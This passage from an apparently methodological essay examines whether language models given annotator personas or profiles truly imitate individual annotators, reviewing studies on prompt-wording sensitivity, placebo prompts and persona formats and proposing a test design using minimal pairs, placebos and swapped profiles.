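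Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers moved significantly in the same direction as people's, by 25 points. Three base Llama 2 models moved 42 to 60 points the other way, and the remaining five models showed no significant change. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions also shifted by 12 points when the researchers added typing errors and by 23 when they jumbled letters within words. Earlier research had found that these changes don't affect people's answers. The model's apparently human reaction to "forbid" may therefore have been part of a general instability in its answers.

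Some pairs also differed by much more than one word. In one, the original question was whether advertisers could use facial recognition to see how people respond to displays, and the modified question was about companies tracking their employees' attendance. Someone could reasonably accept one and want to forbid the other, so a changed answer would not be evidence of the verb's effect.

All nine models are long out of date, but recent papers still raise the concern. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested, in English, German and Polish, whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. It concluded that models are poorly suited to simulating people's survey answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, still cites the result of Tjuatja and colleagues.

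Tjuatja and colleagues also found that the models whose answers best matched the public's did not necessarily react to wording as people do. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a related model matched public opinion about equally well but reacted very differently to changes in wording. Likewise, a model that uses each label as often as an annotator does would not necessarily react to wording as that annotator would.

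### A minimal pair for a strict and a lenient annotator

No published experiment seems to have changed a negation or a single word and checked whether a model reacts as one particular annotator would. The test is simple. It needs a minimal pair (two items that differ in only one word) and two annotators who react differently to the change.

Suppose the premise is "The committee criticised the plan at its May meeting." A strict annotator accepts a hypothesis only if the premise supports every word at full strength, while a lenient one accepts it if the general meaning is right. They might label three hypotheses as follows.

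| Hypothesis | Strict annotator | Lenient annotator |
|---|---|---|
| The committee criticised the plan. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The committee condemned the plan. | Neutral | Entailment |
| The committee praised the plan. | Contradiction | Contradiction |

"Criticised" and "condemned" form the minimal pair. "Praised" is a control, since replacing a word with its opposite should matter to both annotators. A researcher would give a model each annotator's profile in turn and compare its labels for the three hypotheses, keeping the hypotheses in the same order.

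| Labels with the strict profile | Labels with the lenient profile | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Entailment, entailment, contradiction | Imitation of both annotators |
| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | The model's own strictness, whatever the profile |
| Entailment, entailment, contradiction | Entailment, entailment, contradiction | The model's own leniency, whatever the profile |
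| Neutral, neutral, contradiction | Entailment, entailment, contradiction | General caution, not attention to wording |

In the last row, the strict profile makes the model choose neutral for "condemned", as the strict annotator does, but also for "criticised", which repeats the premise. To imitate both annotators, the model would have to change its label between the two words under the strict profile and keep the same label under the lenient one.

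A single pair could produce the right pattern by luck, so the test needs many pairs and real labels from both annotators. Survey researchers often show each wording to a different half of their sample. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) recommends this design as a check on wording effects in its review of earlier work. The design can't work for an individual, who has to label both versions. Showing the versions weeks apart would make the changed word less obvious, but people also change their labels on identical items. In the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, they did so for about 27% of NLI items.

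The annotators should therefore also label some identical items twice. If both changed 27% of their labels on identical items, but the strict annotator changed 65% and the lenient one 35% when a word was changed, the wording would account for roughly 38 percentage points for the strict annotator and 8 for the lenient one, a gap of 30 points. With 100 pairs, chance would typically move that gap by about seven points. A faithful model should show a similar gap, and its labels should change on many of the same pairs.

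Even that result could show only that the model followed an instruction, if the profile names the habit being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of psychological effects in language models, raises this problem about its own personas. It described one persona as comfortable disagreeing with others and then measured behaviour closely related to disagreement. Similarly, a model told that an annotator is "very strict about word precision" could choose neutral for "condemned" without having learned anything about how that person reads.

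Examples of the annotator's past labels would make a better test if they contained none of the words in the minimal pairs and no explanations that mention strictness. The model would then have to infer from other items how much differences in wording matter to that annotator.

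## Telling imitation apart from the effects of prompt wording

A model's labels change when a prompt describes a different annotator, but they also change when the prompt is reworded or mentions something irrelevant to labelling. To count as evidence of imitation, a change in labels therefore has to be distinguishable from these effects and bring the labels closer to the target annotator's.

A persona's effect can be distinguished from that of an irrelevant prompt detail even when its changes are no larger on average. Suppose an irrelevant detail moves 25 of 100 ratings by one step, 13 up and 12 down, while a persona moves 25 by one step, all up. The average size of the change is 0.25 in both cases, but the net change is 0.01 for the irrelevant detail and 0.25 for the persona. Noise is very unlikely to produce such a consistent shift, but the shift could still be wrong for the annotator being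 imitated.

### Height, zodiac sign and house number

In a study of culturally dependent matters such as food preferences, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) proposed placebo prompts, which contain irrelevant details such as a favourite planet or a house number. According to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, most models' answers varied so much that the team doubted whether demographic prompting was reliable.

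The later study applied the method to annotation and reached a more hopeful conclusion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,717 emails, each on a five-point scale. A demographic prompt gave the gender, race, age, occupation and education of someone who had rated the text. A placebo prompt gave a random height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour, plus something the person enjoyed. A plain prompt described either nobody or a person of "any gender, any race, any age".

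The researchers then measured how far the ratings moved, on average, from those under the plain prompt. For each trait, the table shows the range from the smallest average shift to the largest across that trait's values, excluding groups with fewer than 100 ratings.

| Detail in the prompt | GPT-4o, offensiveness | Claude, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness | Claude, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
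| Gender | 0.18–0.29 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.24–0.26 | 0.17–0.22 |
| Race | 0.18–0.22 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.20–0.24 |
| Age | 0.16–0.22 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.17–0.24 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Education | 0.18–0.21 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.23–0.26 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Average, demographic prompts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Height | 0.20–0.28 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.18–0.20 |
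| Zodiac sign | 0.21–0.29 | 0.17–0.27 | 0.24–0.27 | 0.17–0.20 |
| House number | 0.22–0.27 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.25–0.28 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Favourite colour | 0.21–0.27 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.16–0.21 |
| Enjoys food, sleep or friends | 0.23–0.25 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Average, placebo prompts | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Placebos moved both models' offensiveness ratings more than demographic traits did. On politeness, the two kinds of prompt had about the same effect.

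In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, the researchers judged the effects of demographic prompts to be more systematic than those of placebo prompts because they differed between values of the same trait. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 for non-binary personas and 0.18 for male ones, and Claude's politeness ratings moved further for older personas. The researchers saw no notable differences between placebo values.

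The table supports them only in part. A persona born under Cancer also moved GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.29, and the figure for non-binary personas comes from only 124 ratings. Claude's offensiveness ratings depended more on the zodiac sign than on any demographic trait. Claude's politeness ratings were the exception, moving by 0.16 for the youngest personas and 0.26 for those over 65, with a fairly steady rise in between, while no placebo detail had a range wider than 0.05. Occupation and education had wide ranges too, but these may partly reflect age, since the prompts used real people's traits and most retired people are old.

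Age therefore seems to have had a systematic effect on one model in one task, but this is not evidence of imitation. The measure ignores direction, so it can't show whether older personas made Claude's ratings higher or lower. The study also compared the persona ratings only with the model's ratings without a persona, not with the ratings of people with the traits in the prompts. Without a persona, Claude's politeness ratings were not significantly further from older people's than from younger people's, so there was no obvious age difference for an older persona to reduce. Each experiment ran only once, so random variation between runs could account for part of every figure in the table.

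### The format of a persona

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024. The placebo experiment also described all its personas similarly. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* kept the group constant and varied the description. The researchers derived three ways of assigning a role from the prompts in 47 earlier papers: telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", asking it to think of a Hispanic woman, or presenting her traits as answers in an interview. They combined these with three ways of signalling the traits: ordinary words, survey-style categories, or just a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

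Five open models then responded to prompts in the nine formats, writing self-descriptions and social media bios and answering 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Interview-style prompts and names led to less stereotyped descriptions and to answers closer to those of real members of the group. OLMo 2 (7 billion parameters) did best, outperforming the largest model, Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Some models wrote up to 10.5% of their texts for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English.

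None of these tasks was annotation, so the effect on labels may be smaller or larger. But if "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Ms. Garcia" lead to different labels, at most one set can accurately reflect how Hispanic women label. A study that uses only one prompt format can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of how the prompt presents them.

### Rewording the same request

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured how much wording alone can change a model's choice. They gave a model the same two business descriptions and asked which business was more likely to succeed. They drew 20 answers for each version of the question and compared the model's probability of choosing a given business across versions.

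| Change to the question | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 (not significant) |
| Verbs turned into nouns | 17 |
| Restructured clauses | 8 to 28, depending on the wording it is compared with |
| A famous backer instead of an unknown one | 13 |
| The viewpoint of a founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| The viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of an investor | 69 |

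Changing the investor into a founder moved the model's answer about as far as turning verbs into nouns did, so a test of only those two roles couldn't establish that the model understood how founders and investors differ. The activist role moved the answer by 69 points, and no rewording came close to that. The model evidently reacted to the role, but the experiment included no real activists whose choices could be compared with the model's. All the figures come from one pair of descriptions, so they can't show how large such effects usually are.

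A much broader test confirms that rewording matters. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models judge dialogues, answers and summaries from 12 datasets, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of judgment. For example, one prompt was "Is the response understandable?", and a paraphrase of it used the phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". Human readers confirmed that the prompts described largely the same task.

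The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of labels. When the models received the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average was much lower, though the paper reports it as 0.24 in the text and 0.40 in the results table. The models were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from the evidence (0.69) and much less consistent when rating the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). Agreement was not noticeably better between prompts that were closer in meaning.

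These figures come from runs at an almost deterministic setting. At a more random setting, kappa fell to 0.39 even when the prompt stayed the same. Sampling alone can produce about as much disagreement as rewording, so running each prompt only once at such a setting isn't enough to separate the two effects.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) found that prompt wording had large effects on accuracy as well. Two small models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a number, a person or a place. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, ten formal and ten conversational. Across these prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini did best with an instruction to "examine the meaning of the question" and worst with a prompt that began "If someone asks the following question".

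On a second task, the models rated the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale. Their average closeness to the correct rating hardly depended on the prompt wording, varying by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and about three for Llama. Liu concluded that factual knowledge anchors a model's answers. But the individual labels, which are what matter for imitation, were much less stable. Pairs of prompts produced identical ratings for only 46% to 71% of the statements.

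These ranges cast doubt on many comparisons between prompting methods. On VariErr, Qwen3-4B's best prompt matched only about seven percentage points more labels than a bare name, and the gains in individual accuracy from demographic personas were even smaller. NLI labels may be steadier than Liu's question types, but when each prompt is tested in only one wording, gaps of this size could easily be partly due to the wording.

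### Reworded guidelines and ambiguous texts

Wording affects human annotators too. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task had not changed. In their own experiment, ten freelancers rated 650 items under the same reworded instructions as the models and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The researchers rescaled the human figures to a 0–1 range, which may make them look better than ordinary kappas. Even so, the earlier study's drop of 0.09 among people is far smaller than the drop among models.

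Some sensitivity to the prompt is consistent with accurate imitation. If new guidelines would change an annotator's labels, they should also change the labels of a model that imitates that annotator faithfully. But annotators never read their own profiles, so rewording a profile can't affect how they label. If the rewording changes the model's labels, the model must be wrong under at least one of the two wordings.

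Sensitivity to prompts may also reflect ambiguity in the texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, then gave the same instructions to 13 models ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5. Two randomly chosen models gave a text different labels about 8% of the time when the three people agreed on it, and about a quarter of the time when they disagreed. Most models were also more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts the three had labelled differently.

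A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the probability that a model labels an item neutral is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where *m* is the balance of evidence for neutral. Suppose also that a new wording adds 0.4 to *m* for every item. On an open item with *m* = 0, the probability rises from 50% to 60%. On a clear item with *m* = 3, it rises only from 95% to 97%. The wording pushes equally hard on both items, but it changes far more labels among the open ones.

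Prompt sensitivity is therefore not always a defect. A model whose answer to the wax models item changes with the prompt wording may be responding to a real ambiguity. In one of the political science tasks, clearer instructions raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha), and most of the recent models also agreed with them more.

Annotators' habits matter most on ambiguous items, where a stray phrase can also most easily change a label. This overlap makes imitation harder to tell apart from the effects of prompt wording. A persona that mainly changes the labels of disputed items may seem to reflect where annotators differ, but an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a house number, could produce the same pattern.

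### Two opposite profiles of Annotator 3

The wording of a written profile depends on the model that writes it. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B produced contradictory profiles of VariErr's Annotator 3, although Chen and colleagues almost certainly gave both models the same 50 annotations.

| | Llama-3.2-3B's profile | Qwen3-4B's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | "Tends to be lenient" | "Very strict" |
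| Evidence | Infers relationships from context and needs no explicit evidence | Relies only on what the premise states or directly implies |
| Ambiguity | Allows for some | Chooses neutral |
| Typical wording | "No info", "irrelevant" | "No info", "irrelevant", "not mentioned" |

The profiles match on the phrases, which a model can copy straight from the examples, but differ on how the annotator makes decisions, which a model has to infer.

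The instruction for writing the profiles probably contributed to this. It required a comment on strictness, whether or not the examples supported one, and included only one annotator's answers. Strictness is relative, and without other people's labels for the same items, a model has little except its own standards to judge it against. Qwen's standards were apparently severe, since it described seven of the eight annotators in VariErr and R2 as highly or very strict and the other as moderately strict.

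Annotator 3's label shares don't show whether this person was lenient or strict. Annotator 3 chose neutral less often than the other three, which could suggest a lenient reader who needs only modest evidence to choose entailment or contradiction. But the same person also chose contradiction more often, perhaps because a small mismatch such as "only" for "also" was enough to reject a hypothesis.

It is also unclear how much the disagreement affects the labels, because each model used only the profiles it had written. Llama matched 33.8% of the VariErr labels with its profiles and 31.5% with a bare name, and Qwen's gain was just as small. A researcher could separate the effect of the description from the habits of the model reading it by swapping Llama's and Qwen's profiles of Annotator 3. Profiles might also improve if the model writing them were shown how other annotators had labelled the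 same 50 items and had to explain how the target differed.

### A test design

A convincing test would compare the labels a model produces for held-out items when given each annotator's own profile, the other annotators' profiles and placebo profiles. For VariErr, the held-out items would ideally be new ones labelled by the same four people, because newer models may have been trained on the published annotations.

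A placebo profile should have the same length and layout as a real one. A shortened example might be:

> This annotator lives at number 45, was born under Libra and prefers green to blue.

Several placebos are better than one, because a model may associate even a seemingly irrelevant detail with a way of labelling. For instance, a note that the annotator keeps a tidy desk could suggest a strict annotator.

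Let *M*(*s*, *t*) be the proportion of annotator *t*'s labels that the model matches when it has the profile of annotator *s*. The advantage of the person's own profile is then

*G*(*t*) = *M*(*t*, *t*) − (average of *M*(*s*, *t*) over the other annotators *s*)

Swapping profiles requires no additional labels from the model, because the labels it produces with each profile can be compared with those of all four people. The imitation score that Chen and colleagues use already includes such a comparison, but it measures how recognisable the output is. Their main experiments include no placebos or reworded profiles.

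Each profile also needs several paraphrases that preserve the strength of every claim, since replacing "very strict" with "careful" would describe a different annotator. People could check the paraphrases, as they did for the reworded judge prompts. The researcher would average *G*(*t*) over the paraphrases and see how much it varies between them. Running each prompt at least twice would show how much of that variation is random.

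Finally, several models should write profiles from the same past labels. Annotator 2's real share of neutral labels is 15 percentage points higher than Annotator 3's. Suppose the labelling model chooses neutral for 57% of items with one writer's profile of Annotator 2 and 45% with the same writer's profile of Annotator 3. With a second writer's profiles, the shares are 47% and 36%. Changing the writer moves each share by nine or ten points, but the difference between the annotators stays close to its real size, at 12 points with the first writer and 11 with the second. If the second writer's profiles had led to 41% and 49%, the order would have reversed, and any conclusion about the two people would depend on which model had described them.

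The possible outcomes point to different explanations:

| Result on the new items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one profile change as many labels as a change of annotator, and a person's own profile has no advantage | The model is reacting to wording |
| Own and swapped profiles do equally well, and both do better than placebos | Profiles help with the task, whoever they describe |
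| Own profiles do no better than placebos, but swapped profiles do worse | The model follows the profiles, but the right one adds nothing to its default labels |
| Own profiles do better than both, but only with one writer | The result depends on how that writer describes people |
| Own profiles do better than both, across paraphrases and writers | The model is imitating something particular to the annotator |

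With four annotators, three writers and five wordings of each profile, the test needs 60 profiles. With 20 placebos added and 100 items to label, the model produces 8,000 labels, or 16,000 if every prompt runs twice, which is a small job for a language model. The annotators' own labels are scarcer. Suppose that Annotator 2's own profile and a swapped one lead to different labels on 20 of 100 items, and that the model matches Annotator 2 on 12 of those items with the own profile and on 5 with the swapped one. The own profile has a seven-point advantage, but chance would typically move that figure by about four points. If all four annotators showed the same advantage, their own profiles would produce 28 more matches in total, against a typical chance variation of about eight.
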